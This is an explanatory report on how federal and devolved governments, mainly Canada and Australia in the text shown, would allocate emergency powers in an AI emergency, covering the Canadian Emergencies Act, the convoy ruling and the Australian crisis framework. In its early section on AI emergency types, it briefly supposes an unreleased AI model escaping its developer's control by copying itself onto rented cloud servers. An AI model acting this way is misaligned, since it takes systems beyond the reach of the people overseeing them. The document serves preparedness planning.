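# How Canada, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom would divide emergency powers in an AI emergency

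## What is an AI emergency, and why does it strain a divided system of government?

An AI emergency is a fast-moving crisis that ordinary arrangements cannot handle and in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a main cause, tool or carrier of serious harm. If one hospital's diagnostic software misreads scans, the problem is serious, but the hospital's managers and regulator can deal with it. It becomes an emergency if the fault appears the same morning in every hospital that uses the software and nobody has both the knowledge and the legal power to stop it.

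In Canada, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, no single government would handle an AI emergency. Each country has a central government and subnational ones: the Canadian provinces and territories, the Australian states and territories, the German Länder, and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Legislators wrote most of these countries' emergency laws with floods, epidemics, war and unrest in mind. Under these laws, which government acts depends largely on the kind of danger and where it strikes, and an AI emergency may be hard to classify on either basis.

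Writers differ on how broadly to define an AI emergency. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an "AI incident" broadly, as any event where the development, use or failure of an AI system leads, even indirectly, to injury, loss of property, infringed rights or disrupted critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as energy, water, health, transport and communications, whose failure would seriously harm society. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reserves "catastrophe" for events that could cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. The definition used here falls between the two and has no casualty threshold, because governments have to decide whether they face an emergency before anyone has counted the harm.

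### Three types of AI emergency

AI-driven cyberattacks on essential services are the type of AI emergency with the most official warnings. On 5 December 2026 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), in which "super intelligence" is the term that a presidential order prescribes for AI. The FBI said that since at least October attackers had used AI to automate several stages of a break-in, from scouting a network to removing its data, against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said that attackers were exploiting the same kinds of weaknesses as before, but that AI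 had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. In November 2026 the NCSC's notice *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. The attacks the FBI describes involve intrusion and data theft, which are less severe than a region losing its power or water.

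Failure or loss of control of a widely used AI system can range from a harmful product that its developer can still switch off to a system that nobody can switch off. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, provided an example from the milder end in 2026. At the peak, people were using it to produce about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour, according to figures cited by Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They judged that a single image might rate as a moderate harm, but that the images together rated as severe.

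At the other end, loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical unreleased model that copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud servers. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), policymakers have to act without a shared, usable understanding of the term. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, expect that critical failures of advanced models could widely disrupt essential services and infrastructure.

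People can use AI to deceive the public on a large scale during another crisis without any failure of the AI system. In August 2026, wildfires in British Columbia forced thousands of people from their homes (Euronews, *Over 20,000 flee wildfires as British Columbia declares state of emergency*, 2026). Realistic AI-generated videos of firefighters and wildfire service staff then appeared on YouTube. In Daflos (2026), *B.C. wildfires being exploited by bad actors, Russian operatives, profiteers*, the province's forests minister complains that such videos will "fool anyone", and its premier warns that false material spreads quickly when people have no official photographs or video. Researchers attributed most of the misleading posts to profit-seeking, though one political scientist thought that posts about Canadian aid to Ukraine warranted an investigation into possible Russian involvement.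 The month before, false disaster reports that people in China had made with AI disrupted emergency operations there, according to an entry in the OECD's international incident monitor, *AI-Generated Misinformation Causes Public Harm and Disrupts Disaster Response in China* (2026).

Fakes are dangerous largely because they spread quickly. Viral posts can draw half of their engagement in under two hours, faster than most fact-checkers work, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications* (2025). The same article notes that people who know fakes exist may hesitate when a genuine warning arrives. In British Columbia, the fakes added to an emergency caused by the fire. Deception would meet the definition of an AI emergency if it did serious harm of its own, for instance by sending evacuees down a road the fire had already reached.

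### Five tasks that someone must hold

Any system for handling emergencies has to assign five tasks, and a divided system rarely gives them all to the same body.

The first task is to detect the emergency. A technician at one hospital sees a failed server, but only someone with information from many hospitals can tell that the failures are connected. With AI, a company may hold that information. Chatham House, the London policy institute, points out in its March 2026 study of AI crises that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail.

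An emergency declaration is a formal legal act that makes special powers available for a limited time. The law has to settle who may make one, on what evidence, and who can end it. A lead agency is the department or body that a government has named in advance to coordinate its response to a given kind of crisis. If an AI-driven attack shuts down hospitals, the health ministry, the cyber agency and the police could each plausibly claim the lead, and arguing about it would delay the response.

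To give companies orders, a government needs a power of company direction, which lets it issue binding orders to an AI developer, cloud provider, data centre or infrastructure operator to act, stop or hand over information. Some emergency laws contain powers broad enough to cover such orders, and Chatham House is among those who want governments to prepare new powers. The last task, consequence management, is dealing with the effects of a crisis, whatever its cause. Ambulance crews, hospital managers and the people who find generators and drinking water do this work.

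These tasks are harder to coordinate when each body lacks powers that the others hold. A regional government may be able to declare an emergency but not to order a cloud provider to act, while the central agency that understands the attack runs no hospitals.

### Federation, devolution and the bottom-up rule

Canada, Australia and Germany are federations, so their constitutions give both the central and regional governments powers that neither can remove alone. If the central government oversteps, a province, state or Land can challenge it in court and may win. Under devolution in the United Kingdom, the central parliament at Westminster hands powers to regional governments but keeps the legal right to legislate for those regions. Westminster could therefore pass a law about hospitals in Scotland during a crisis even if the Scottish government objected, and the restraint on doing so is mainly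 political.

The difference between a federation and a devolved system matters most when governments disagree. Suppose a central minister wants to take charge of every hospital in the country and a regional minister refuses. In a federation, the outcome depends on the central government's constitutional powers, which may only allow it to offer help. Under devolution, the central government can legally take charge if it has the time and the parliamentary votes, and if it is willing to override an elected government during an emergency.

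Early in an ordinary disaster, though, the two systems look much alike because both follow a bottom-up rule. Local and regional bodies act first and ask the level above for help when they cannot cope. When a river floods a town, the local fire service rescues people and the council opens a shelter. The regional government sends crews from elsewhere, and if that is not enough, it asks the centre for helicopters or soldiers. This rule makes sense because local responders are already there, know the area, and run most of the services people need. It also protects regional autonomy, since the centre normally steps in only when asked. The centre also learns from each request what has run out and where.

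### Where AI strains the rule

The bottom-up rule works best when one town floods and a dry neighbour can help. If an attack hits software that both towns use, neither has anything to lend. The towns may also not request help for some hours, because each sees a small fault that it thinks it can fix. Digital failures have already followed this pattern without AI, most famously in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. The AI-assisted attacks of late 2026 had no single location either. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

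The cause may also lie with a company in another country. A mayor who can order people to leave a flood plain cannot order a developer in California to withdraw a model. The mayor can ask a higher level of government for help, but even the central government may have no power to compel a foreign company and have to rely on diplomacy. British Columbia had a small version of this problem during the fires, when some of the accounts posting misleading material turned out to be American.

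Technical knowledge is also unevenly spread. In a flood, local people know more than the ministry does, and they pass information up when they ask for help. In an AI emergency, the useful knowledge is more likely to start with the developer, the national cyber agency or a national AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models. Chatham House notes that these institutes have agreements with leading developers that give them access other institutions lack. A regional emergency manager may have to wait for the developer or a national body to explain what is happening.

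Evidence of an AI emergency may come late. On 3 November 2026, British officials could point to a surge in newly found software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in their exploitation, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later the NCSC announced the rise in AI-assisted attacks and dated it back to September. Working out who or what caused an event, known as attribution, can take longer still. In the weeks before the FBI's December notice, outages hit Microsoft platforms and several US federal agencies. Officials blamed most of them on technical faults, but the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident. The FBI has not publicly identified the people behind the AI campaigns. A government whose powers depend on whether it faces an accident, a crime or an act of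 war could still be waiting to find out long after the damage is done.

Each of these difficulties also arises in other emergencies. Epidemics cross regional borders, and chemical plants can have foreign owners. But an AI emergency could bring all of these difficulties at once, within hours. The bottom-up rule still mostly applies to managing the consequences. A patient on a ventilator needs a generator whether the power failed because of an attack, a faulty model or a storm, and the people who can bring one are nearby. The pressure to centralise is strongest in detection, attribution and dealings with companies.

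### What AI crisis planning lacks

Researchers have written far more about preventing AI disasters than about responding to them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to focus on the ability to detect and prepare for urgent AI threats. Gruetzemacher (2026) still found very little work on what to do once a system is operating outside human control. The World Internet Conference compared public evidence on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions, but fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and the reviewers found especially clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises. A review of public documents will miss secret plans, but those plans would be of limited use to regional governments that had never seen them.

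Lawmakers have moved fastest on incident reporting. California, New York and the European Union all have laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents. But The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, points out that "reporting is not response". Reports may also come too late to help. Gomez and colleagues found that the European and Californian rules mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Under the Californian law, for example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Local services would be coping with the disruption for most of that time.

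Mengesha and colleagues also argue that reporting laws presume a government that can trace the cause, contain the system and repair the damage, and they doubt that such a government already exists. They compared a range of crisis scenarios with a list of things a government might need to do, and asked which of these it could improvise. They judged that all but one of the 13 capabilities they rated would need advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them, whereas existing institutions could handle part of a cyber crisis. The exercise was a pilot that covered 13 of 65 capabilities, with no more than two ratings of each, and the researchers treat the results as tentative.

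Their most practical advice, which takes few resources to follow, is to name a lead institution for each class of crisis beforehand and check that its contacts with developers, suppliers and allied regulators work. However, their method treats "a government" as a single actor. Where a province runs the hospitals and the central government runs the cyber agency, naming one lead requires one government to agree in advance to follow the other during a crisis whose cause neither may yet understand.

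## In Canada, when could Ottawa take over from the provinces?

Canadian provinces run the hospitals and most of the policing, and own or regulate most of the electricity supply, so most AI emergencies would begin as provincial emergencies. The federal government in Ottawa governs some fields directly, including banking and telecommunications. To give orders in provincial fields, it would normally have to declare a national emergency under the Emergencies Act. It has done so once, in response to the protest convoys of February 2022, and two courts have since ruled that it broke the law. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal.

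### What a province can order

Each province has its own emergency statute, and these generally define emergencies broadly enough to include one caused by AI. Alberta's Emergency Management Act covers any event, whatever its cause, that requires prompt coordination, or special rules on people or property, to protect people or limit damage. Ontario's Emergency Management and Civil Protection Act, as it stood when the province used it against the convoys, covered major dangers from natural forces, disease, accidents and human acts, intentional or not. It would therefore have applied to both an attack and a malfunction. Quebec's Civil Protection Act of 2001, which the province replaced in 2024, listed technological failure as a possible cause of a major disaster.

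The provinces' emergency powers differ more than their definitions of an emergency. Ontario's cabinet could close premises, restrict travel, use private property and require anyone to disclose information needed for the response. The premier could declare the emergency alone for up to 72 hours if there was no time to wait for cabinet. Ontario could only authorise qualified people to provide services, whereas Alberta can require them to. In an AI emergency, that difference could determine whether a province can compel a software engineer to help restore a hospital's records. Quebec's 2001 act let the cabinet close establishments, cut off power and water, requisition supplies and ration essential goods.

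With powers like these, a province could probably shut down a data centre on its own territory, but its orders would not bind a data centre in another province, let alone a foreign developer.

### How a request reaches Ottawa

In a Canadian emergency, lower levels of government usually ask higher ones for help, as they did early in the convoy protests. The mayor of Ottawa asked the Ontario and federal governments for more resources on 3 February 2022 and declared a local emergency three days later. Ontario declared a provincial emergency on 11 February. Alberta had also written to the federal government for equipment and staff to clear trucks from a border crossing. A province can also call on the armed forces to help suppress a riot or disturbance that it cannot control.

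Canada's *Emergency Management Act* (2007) makes a federal minister responsible for coordinating emergency management and requires each minister to plan for the risks in their own field. Federal bodies may respond to a provincial emergency only if the province asks for help or has already agreed to it. The Government Operations Centre, part of Public Safety Canada, handles day-to-day coordination using the Federal Emergency Response Plan of 2011. In a national crisis, the prime minister can also convene the Incident Response Group, made up of ministers and senior officials.

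None of these arrangements is specific to AI. The response plan covers all hazards, so it would apply to an AI emergency, but it does not name a lead agency for one. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security would be the obvious choice for an attack, but less obvious if a model malfunctioned without any intruder. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, has no power to give orders.

### The test for a national emergency

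Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) replaced the War Measures Act, under which a cabinet declaration was conclusive proof that an emergency existed. The newer act lets the Governor in Council, in practice the federal cabinet, declare an emergency only if it believes "on reasonable grounds" that one exists. Lawmakers chose those words so that people could challenge the decision in court.

Under the general test in section 3, the situation must be urgent, critical and temporary, and no other law of Canada can be enough to deal with it effectively. It must also either seriously endanger the lives, health or safety of Canadians and exceed the capacity or authority of a province, or seriously threaten the federal government's ability to preserve the country's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity.

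An AI-driven attack that closed hospitals in several provinces would plausibly endanger lives. It could be harder to show that no other law can deal with the attack effectively, as the Emergencies Act requires, particularly where federal cyber legislation lets ministers direct the operators of critical systems. Meeting this requirement becomes harder as Parliament creates more powers for ordinary use.

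The emergency must pass the general test and also fit one of four kinds, each with its own causes, powers and time limit.

| Kind | Required cause | Initial limit | Consulting the provinces | Powers most relevant to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public welfare | Natural event, disease, accident or pollution | 90 days | Every directly affected province, beforehand | Requisition property; direct people to provide essential services |
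| Public order | Threat to the security of Canada | 30 days | Every affected province, usually beforehand | Ban the use of specified property; take control of public utilities |
| International | Coercion or serious force involving Canada and another country | 60 days | As far as cabinet thinks appropriate and practicable | Control any specified industry or service |
| War | Real or imminent armed conflict involving Canada or an ally | 120 days | As far as cabinet thinks appropriate and practicable | Almost any order except conscription |

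Consultation does not normally give a province a veto, except when the emergency is in a single province. Cabinet cannot declare a public order emergency whose effects are confined to one province unless that province indicates that it cannot cope. For public welfare emergencies, the rule also applies when the direct effects occur "principally" in one province. If a software fault crippled Ontario's hospitals and caused minor trouble in Manitoba, Ottawa would probably have to wait until Ontario indicated that it could not cope.

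Even after a declaration, provincial and municipal governments keep control of their police, except possibly in a war emergency, for which the act has no rule on police control. Outside a war emergency, federal orders must not "unduly impair" a province's own emergency measures. The Government of Canada can impose a fine of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars on anyone who disobeys an emergency order, a small amount for a large company, but it can also seek up to five years in prison.

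### Would an AI emergency fit?

If a widely used AI system failed, public welfare would be the natural category. The definition covers the likely effects, including threats to people and property, social disorder and interruptions to essential supplies and services. But its list of causes does not include software, so the failure would have to count as an "accident". A faulty update or a malfunctioning model probably is one in the ordinary sense of the word. A runaway model arguably is too, since its developer did not intend the result. No cabinet has ever declared a public welfare emergency (Ottawa consulted the premiers about using the act in 2020 but did not use it), so judges have not had to decide how broadly to read the word.

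A malicious attack is much harder to call an accident. Cabinet could argue that the attack led to accidents, such as a chemical leak after a plant's controls failed, but that argument is weaker if the attack only switched off the payment system. A public order emergency would fit better. For that category, the act takes its definition of threats from the law governing the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the domestic spy agency. The definition includes espionage or sabotage that is against Canada or detrimental to its interests. An AI-driven attack that disabled a power grid looks like sabotage. Unlike the part of the definition at issue in the convoy case, this part does not mention violence or a political motive, which could matter if the attackers were criminals after money.

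If a foreign state was behind the attack, cabinet could consider declaring an international emergency, which carries the widest peacetime powers over companies. Cabinet could then take control of a specified industry, including its equipment and facilities, which would seem to cover cloud providers and data centres in Canada. To declare the emergency, cabinet would need reasonable grounds to believe that the attack involved another country and amounted to coercion or serious force. A developer's mistake in California would not meet this test, because it would involve another country but no coercion. A war emergency would require an armed conflict, so most cyberattacks would not qualify by themselves.

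Large-scale deception fits the act least well. If fake evacuation videos spread during a wildfire, Ottawa could declare a public welfare emergency because of the fire, but the listed powers cover travel, property and services and do not specifically address false information. A foreign campaign might count as a threat to security, since the CSIS definition includes foreign-influenced activities that are deceptive and harm Canada's interests. That definition would be much harder to apply to the profit-seekers who posted most of the misleading material about British Columbia's fires. In an international emergency, the category that might seem to suit foreign deception best, the act forbids cabinet from using its powers to censor or control the publication of information.

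Classifying emergencies by cause is awkward when the cause is unknown. Suppose hospital systems fail in six provinces and officials suspect a bad update. Cabinet must consult every directly affected province before declaring a public welfare emergency, however urgent the situation. If evidence of an attack turns up two days later, cabinet would probably need a new declaration under a different part of the act. That part lets cabinet act first and consult a province afterwards if the effects reach more than one province and waiting would jeopardise the response. Cabinet could therefore act sooner against sabotage than against a malfunction that put patients in the same danger.

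### What Parliament can undo

A declaration takes effect on the day cabinet issues it. Ministers then have seven sitting days to ask the House of Commons and the Senate to confirm it, and must give both houses their reasons and a report on what the provinces said. If either house votes no, the declaration ends. If Parliament is not sitting, it must normally meet within seven days. Ten senators or twenty members of the Commons can also force a debate on ending the emergency, and a committee of both houses reviews how ministers use their powers.

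After the emergency, cabinet must set up an inquiry within 60 days, and the report must reach Parliament within 360. Few of these demanding requirements delay the first orders. In the opening hours of an AI emergency, the legal limits on Ottawa would be the definitions and the duty to consult.

### The 2022 convoy emergency

The only declaration so far grew out of a protest against COVID-19 rules. In January 2022 the federal government ended an exemption that had let unvaccinated truck drivers enter Canada. Hundreds of vehicles reached Ottawa on 28 January and blocked the city centre. Other protesters blockaded border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge between Windsor and Detroit, which carries about 30% of Canada's road trade with the United States. Police seized 14 firearms at Coutts, Alberta, and charged four people with conspiracy to commit murder.

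Cabinet declared a public order emergency on 14 February, after consulting the provinces that morning. Most of them replied that they could cope and that using the act would be divisive and unnecessary. Only Ontario, British Columbia and Newfoundland appear to have supported using it. Alberta and Manitoba had asked for federal help earlier in the month, but by 14 February both thought the act unnecessary.

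The resulting orders banned assemblies likely to breach the peace by disrupting trade or critical infrastructure, and let police require tow-truck operators to remove vehicles. They also required banks, insurers and crowdfunding platforms to freeze the assets of people involved in the banned assemblies and pass information about them to the police or CSIS. About 257 accounts were temporarily frozen. Police arrested 196 people in Ottawa and cleared the streets. The Commons confirmed the declaration on 21 February, and cabinet revoked it two days later, before the Senate had voted.

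The inquiry under Justice Paul Rouleau concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the very high threshold. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that it had not. He found no national emergency and no threat to security as the act defines it, although he admitted that he might have supported the declaration if he had been in cabinet.

### What the appeal court decided

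On 16 January 2026, the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld that result in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). The three judges accepted that cabinet has wide discretion over whether to use the act, but only once it has met the legal conditions, which they held to be objective.

The government had based its claim of a threat to security on the part of the CSIS definition that covers "serious violence" for a political, religious or ideological purpose. The judges held that serious violence against people means at least bodily harm, and that serious violence against property could include destroying infrastructure that supplies the energy to heat homes. They refused to extend the term to making infrastructure unusable, as the government wanted, partly because that reading could cover all kinds of protests that block pipelines or railways. They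 added that Parliament can change the definition if it is too narrow.

Under this part of the ruling, a cabinet that relied on "serious violence" in an AI emergency could lose even if the disruption was enormous, because cyberattacks often disable systems without physically damaging them. But the judges did not rule on sabotage, because everyone agreed that only the violence provision was relevant to the convoys. A blackout that left people without heat in January would also be far stronger evidence of danger to life than the mostly economic losses of 2022.

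The judges were equally strict about provincial capacity. The government argued that an emergency exceeds a province's capacity once it crosses borders, because no single province can fully resolve it. The judges replied that every cross-border problem would meet that test. They also distinguished a province's inability to act from its unwillingness. Ottawa may not use the act to override a province that has chosen to respond differently, unless the situation threatens Canada's sovereignty, security or territorial integrity. The government had not alleged such a threat.

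The requests for help from Alberta and Manitoba also did not prove that the provinces could not cope. The judges treated ordinary federal help as a normal part of a federation, and cited a 1987 government paper that counted such help towards a province's capacity. In an AI emergency, Ottawa might therefore first have to consider what a province could do with the Cyber Centre's engineers working alongside its own. A declaration could fail if it was based on the provinces' lack of technical knowledge that Ottawa could lend them. This would matter less if the provinces instead lacked legal authority over a company.

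The written record of cabinet's decision also counted against it. CSIS had concluded that the protests did not meet the legal definition of a threat to security. The government's top official asked for another assessment, but cabinet acted before anyone had completed one. The head of the federal police had written that existing powers were not yet exhausted, but the Incident Response Group did not hear her view at its final meeting. Ministers did not address the provinces' objections in the reasons they gave Parliament. A government facing an AI emergency could avoid most of these failings by writing a page or two of reasons, provided that its technical agencies had given it an assessment to base them on.

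The ruling also covered the orders to companies. The judges accepted that the government could freeze the accounts, but found that the rules for sharing financial information breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The rules required no warrant or notice to the people affected, and set a low standard of suspicion. An emergency order that made an AI developer hand over its users' conversations could face the same objection.

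### The argument before the Supreme Court

In the Attorney General of Canada's *Applicant's Memorandum of Argument* of March 2026, the government argues for a further appeal, saying that the judges second-guessed a decision ministers had to make quickly and on limited information. It says a court should ask whether cabinet reasonably believed it had grounds, not decide with hindsight whether the grounds existed. It mentions cyber threats among the fast-moving crises that the ruling could affect. It also objects that, on the appeal court's reading, a complete blockade of the ports could not count as serious violence, even if it cut off food, fuel and medicine.

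This last objection has force for an AI emergency, where disabling a system can be as dangerous as destroying it. The government's claim that the judges gave the provinces a veto is less convincing. The Federal Court of Appeal expressly denied that consultation gives any province a veto, and held that cabinet need not "wait indefinitely" for provinces to decide. Still, a province that is able to act but refuses could block a declaration in practice, unless Ottawa could show a threat to the country's security.

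The government's opponents include two protesters and two civil liberties groups. One of the groups, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, welcomed the January ruling as notice that "even in times of crisis, no government is above the law". *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a legal commentary from Administrative Law Matters, calls the convoy a local affair that began with the city's incompetence and lasted because Ontario was reluctant to get involved. Police elsewhere dismantled blockades with the powers they already had. The commentary's author helped lawyers for the other group, the Canadian Constitution Foundation, but the policing record supports the point about existing powers, since traffic was moving again on the Ambassador Bridge the day before the declaration.

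Alberta and Saskatchewan have joined the case as interveners, which lets them make arguments without being parties. Alberta had told Ottawa on the day of the declaration that the province did not need the act. Saskatchewan asked the appeal judges to apply a stricter standard and decide for themselves whether cabinet had met the act's conditions. It argued that a cabinet that fails to meet them also exceeds the federal government's constitutional powers. The judges declined because no party had challenged the act itself on those grounds, but they interpreted its terms in light of the constitutional division of powers. The government now says the judges had no basis for narrowing a valid law in this way.

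The government also maintains that cabinet and the Governor in Council are legally distinct, and that courts should see only the material formally given to the Governor in Council. The appeal court called the distinction a fiction and allowed evidence from the public inquiry. If the government wins this point, judges reviewing an AI emergency might not see the technical advice that ministers discussed in cabinet, and the public might learn less.

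The Supreme Court granted leave to appeal on 22 October 2026 and let the two civil liberties groups cross-appeal. According to the court's docket, *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), the government must file its main argument by 1 February 2027 and its opponents by 30 March. Interveners who join later have until 10 May. The court has not set a hearing date, so the January ruling will probably remain the leading authority for most of 2027.

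If the Supreme Court upholds that ruling, a declaration in an AI emergency will need evidence that closely fits the wording of the act. Ministers would have a stronger case if they cited sabotage rather than serious violence, and they would have to explain which powers the provinces and existing federal laws lacked. That evidence may not be available in the first hours of an attack. Ottawa would then have to act on requests from the provinces and use its ordinary powers over telecommunications and banking, at least until investigators knew more.

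If the government won the case, ministers would have more room to act on incomplete intelligence, and perhaps to treat the disabling of a power grid or hospital network as serious violence. The ruling would not settle whether a runaway AI model counts as an accident, because the case concerns a different part of the act. If an emergency affected only one province, that province would still have to say that it could not cope. Only Parliament could add software failure to the list of causes, or let cabinet act before consulting the provinces when a public welfare emergency is moving too fast to consult them first.

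## In Australia, what do the states decide and what does the National Emergency Management Agency do?

Australia's states and territories run the hospitals, police, ambulances and fire services, much as Canada's provinces do, and they hold the main powers to give orders in an emergency. A Canadian national declaration is hard to justify and gives Ottawa strong powers over people and companies. Australia's central government, the Commonwealth, can declare a national emergency on much looser grounds, but doing so mostly lets it waive its own paperwork requirements. The Commonwealth's National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) coordinates, convenes and supports, but it cannot command a state.

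### What a state can order

In New South Wales, the State Emergency and Rescue Management Act 1989 lets the premier declare a state of emergency for up to 30 days when life or property is in significant and widespread danger. A minister can then direct state agencies, order evacuations and take control of private property. The act lists fire, flood, epidemic, accident and terrorism only as examples of causes, so a malfunctioning AI system could also count.

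Queensland's Disaster Management Act 2003 comes closer to describing an AI emergency. It covers events with natural or human causes, including the failure of an essential service or infrastructure and an attack against the state. To count as a disaster, an event must also involve death, injury or illness, or severe damage to property or the environment. A loss of hospital records would probably qualify once patients were harmed, but a morning without card payments probably would not.

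Neither premier would have to decide whether the cause was an accident or an attack, a question that could delay a Canadian cabinet. But state orders, like provincial ones in Canada, apply only within the borders of the government that issues them.

### Why the Commonwealth cannot simply take over

The Australian Constitution lists the subjects on which the Commonwealth Parliament may make laws. The list includes defence, quarantine, telecommunications and trading corporations, but not emergencies. Parliament can therefore regulate many of the companies involved in an AI emergency, as it has in the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, but a severe crisis does not give it a general power to run a state's hospitals or direct its police.

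The High Court has accepted that the national government has some inherent authority to respond to a national crisis. In *Pape v Commissioner of Taxation* (2009), it upheld, by four votes to three, one-off payments to taxpayers during the global financial crisis. Paying people is much less intrusive than ordering them to do something, and the case gives the national government little support for taking control of a state's services.

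### What a national emergency declaration does

Parliament passed the National Emergency Declaration Act 2020 after a royal commission into the 2019–20 bushfires recommended such a law. The Governor-General declares the emergency, but in practice the prime minister decides. The prime minister must be satisfied that an emergency has caused or is likely to cause "nationally significant harm", which can mean harm to people, property or the environment, or disruption to an essential service. The act has no list of permitted causes, so an AI emergency would qualify if the harm was great enough.

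Normally, every affected state or territory asks for the declaration in writing. The prime minister can make one without these requests in three situations: when it is not practicable for the states to make them, when the emergency affects Commonwealth interests, or when the nature and severity of the harm make a declaration appropriate. The prime minister must still consult the affected governments if practicable. These exceptions are so broad that a state's refusal would seldom prevent a declaration. For example, an attack on a national benefits system would, almost by definition, affect Commonwealth interests.

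A declaration lasts up to three months, and the Governor-General can extend it. Parliament cannot disallow it, whereas in Canada either house can end an emergency by voting against it. This lighter control makes more sense given how little a declaration does. Ministers can suspend or simplify administrative requirements in Commonwealth law, such as a rule that someone must sign a form in front of a witness. The prime minister can require Commonwealth bodies to report on their stockpiles and other resources. Ministers can also rely on the declaration to use certain emergency powers in other Commonwealth acts. They gain no power to direct a state government, and the declaration does not itself authorise the use of troops.

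The act's best-known test came in March 2022, after floods in south-east Queensland and northern New South Wales. On 9 March, nine days after the river peaked in Lismore, Prime Minister Scott Morrison announced that he would seek a declaration covering both states. Queensland's premier, Annastacia Palaszczuk, objected that the time for one had passed, and Morrison left Queensland out. He could probably have used one of the exceptions to include it, but the political damage from overriding a premier evidently outweighed the benefit of a declaration that added so little to what the Commonwealth could already do.

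An AI emergency might change that calculation, because Commonwealth agencies would have more of the relevant expertise than they do in a flood. But even after a declaration, those agencies would need a state's agreement or some other law to access its computers.

### What NEMA does

The *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework (AGCMF)* (2025), a policy document from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), sets out the Commonwealth's side of emergency management. This version, 4.1, made minor administrative updates to a major rewrite of September 2024. The framework is not a law and gives nobody new legal powers.

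The framework follows the bottom-up rule, but the Commonwealth can offer support when it judges that a crisis will exceed a state's capacity, after consulting the state where practicable. Public expectations of national leadership can also trigger its involvement, so it does not have to wait for a request. PM&C provides for joint management when a crisis affects several states, so an AI emergency that hit all of them at once would bring the Commonwealth in early.

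The National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) runs the National Situation Room, which monitors all kinds of hazards around the clock and to which states can send liaison officers. It also maintains a shared online overview of current crises, keeps a stockpile of emergency supplies and runs an annual programme of exercises. In an AI emergency, staff in the situation room might be the first to notice that hospitals in Perth and Hobart had failed within the same hour, provided that both states had reported the failures.

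NEMA brings people together mainly through the National Coordination Mechanism, a forum where Commonwealth agencies, states and industry can agree on what needs doing. A senior NEMA official chairs or co-chairs it. The Commonwealth introduced the mechanism to involve more organisations than its earlier arrangements had, and made it part of the framework after using it regularly during COVID-19. If a state and a cloud company disagreed about which service to restore first, the chair could get them to discuss it but could not impose a decision on either. The prime minister can also convene the heads of the state and territory governments in National Cabinet.

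### Who leads for each hazard

For each hazard, the framework names a lead minister, a coordinating agency and a senior official, who lead only the Commonwealth's response. The lead minister speaks for the government and works with state counterparts, while other ministers keep their own legal powers. The coordinating agency must maintain a national plan for its hazard, train staff and hold exercises.

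PM&C lists 13 specific hazards, with a final category for anything novel or ambiguous.

| Hazard | Lead minister | Coordinating agency | Senior official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident | Cyber security | Home Affairs, through its National Office of Cyber Security | National Cyber Security Coordinator or another deputy secretary |
| Biosecurity | Agriculture | Agriculture department | Deputy secretary for biosecurity |
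| Energy supply | Energy | Energy department | Deputy secretary for energy |
| Natural disaster | Emergency management | NEMA | NEMA deputy coordinator-general |
| Public health | Health | Health department | Chief Medical Officer |
| Security incident other than terrorism | Home affairs | Home Affairs | Deputy secretary for national security |
| Terrorism | Home affairs | Home Affairs | Counter-Terrorism Coordinator |
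| Offshore petroleum | Resources | Resources department | Deputy secretary for resources |
| International crisis | Foreign affairs | Foreign affairs department | Deputy secretary for consular and crisis management |
| Maritime terrorism | Home affairs | Australian Border Force | Commander, Maritime Border Command |
| Radiological or nuclear incident | Health | Radiation protection agency | Agency's chief executive |
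| Space weather | Emergency management | NEMA | NEMA deputy coordinator-general |
| Transport | Transport | Transport department | Deputy secretary for transport |
| Novel or ambiguous | Emergency management, by default | NEMA, by default | NEMA deputy coordinator-general, by default |

AI is not on the list, although PM&C's definition of a crisis includes "technology-caused" events. The framework would therefore apply to an AI emergency, but who led the response would depend on how officials classified it.

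Many AI emergencies would count as cyber incidents, because the definition covers unwanted or unexpected events that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data, and does not require an attacker. If a hospital network went down, the National Cyber Security Coordinator could lead coordination whether the cause was an intruder or a faulty model.

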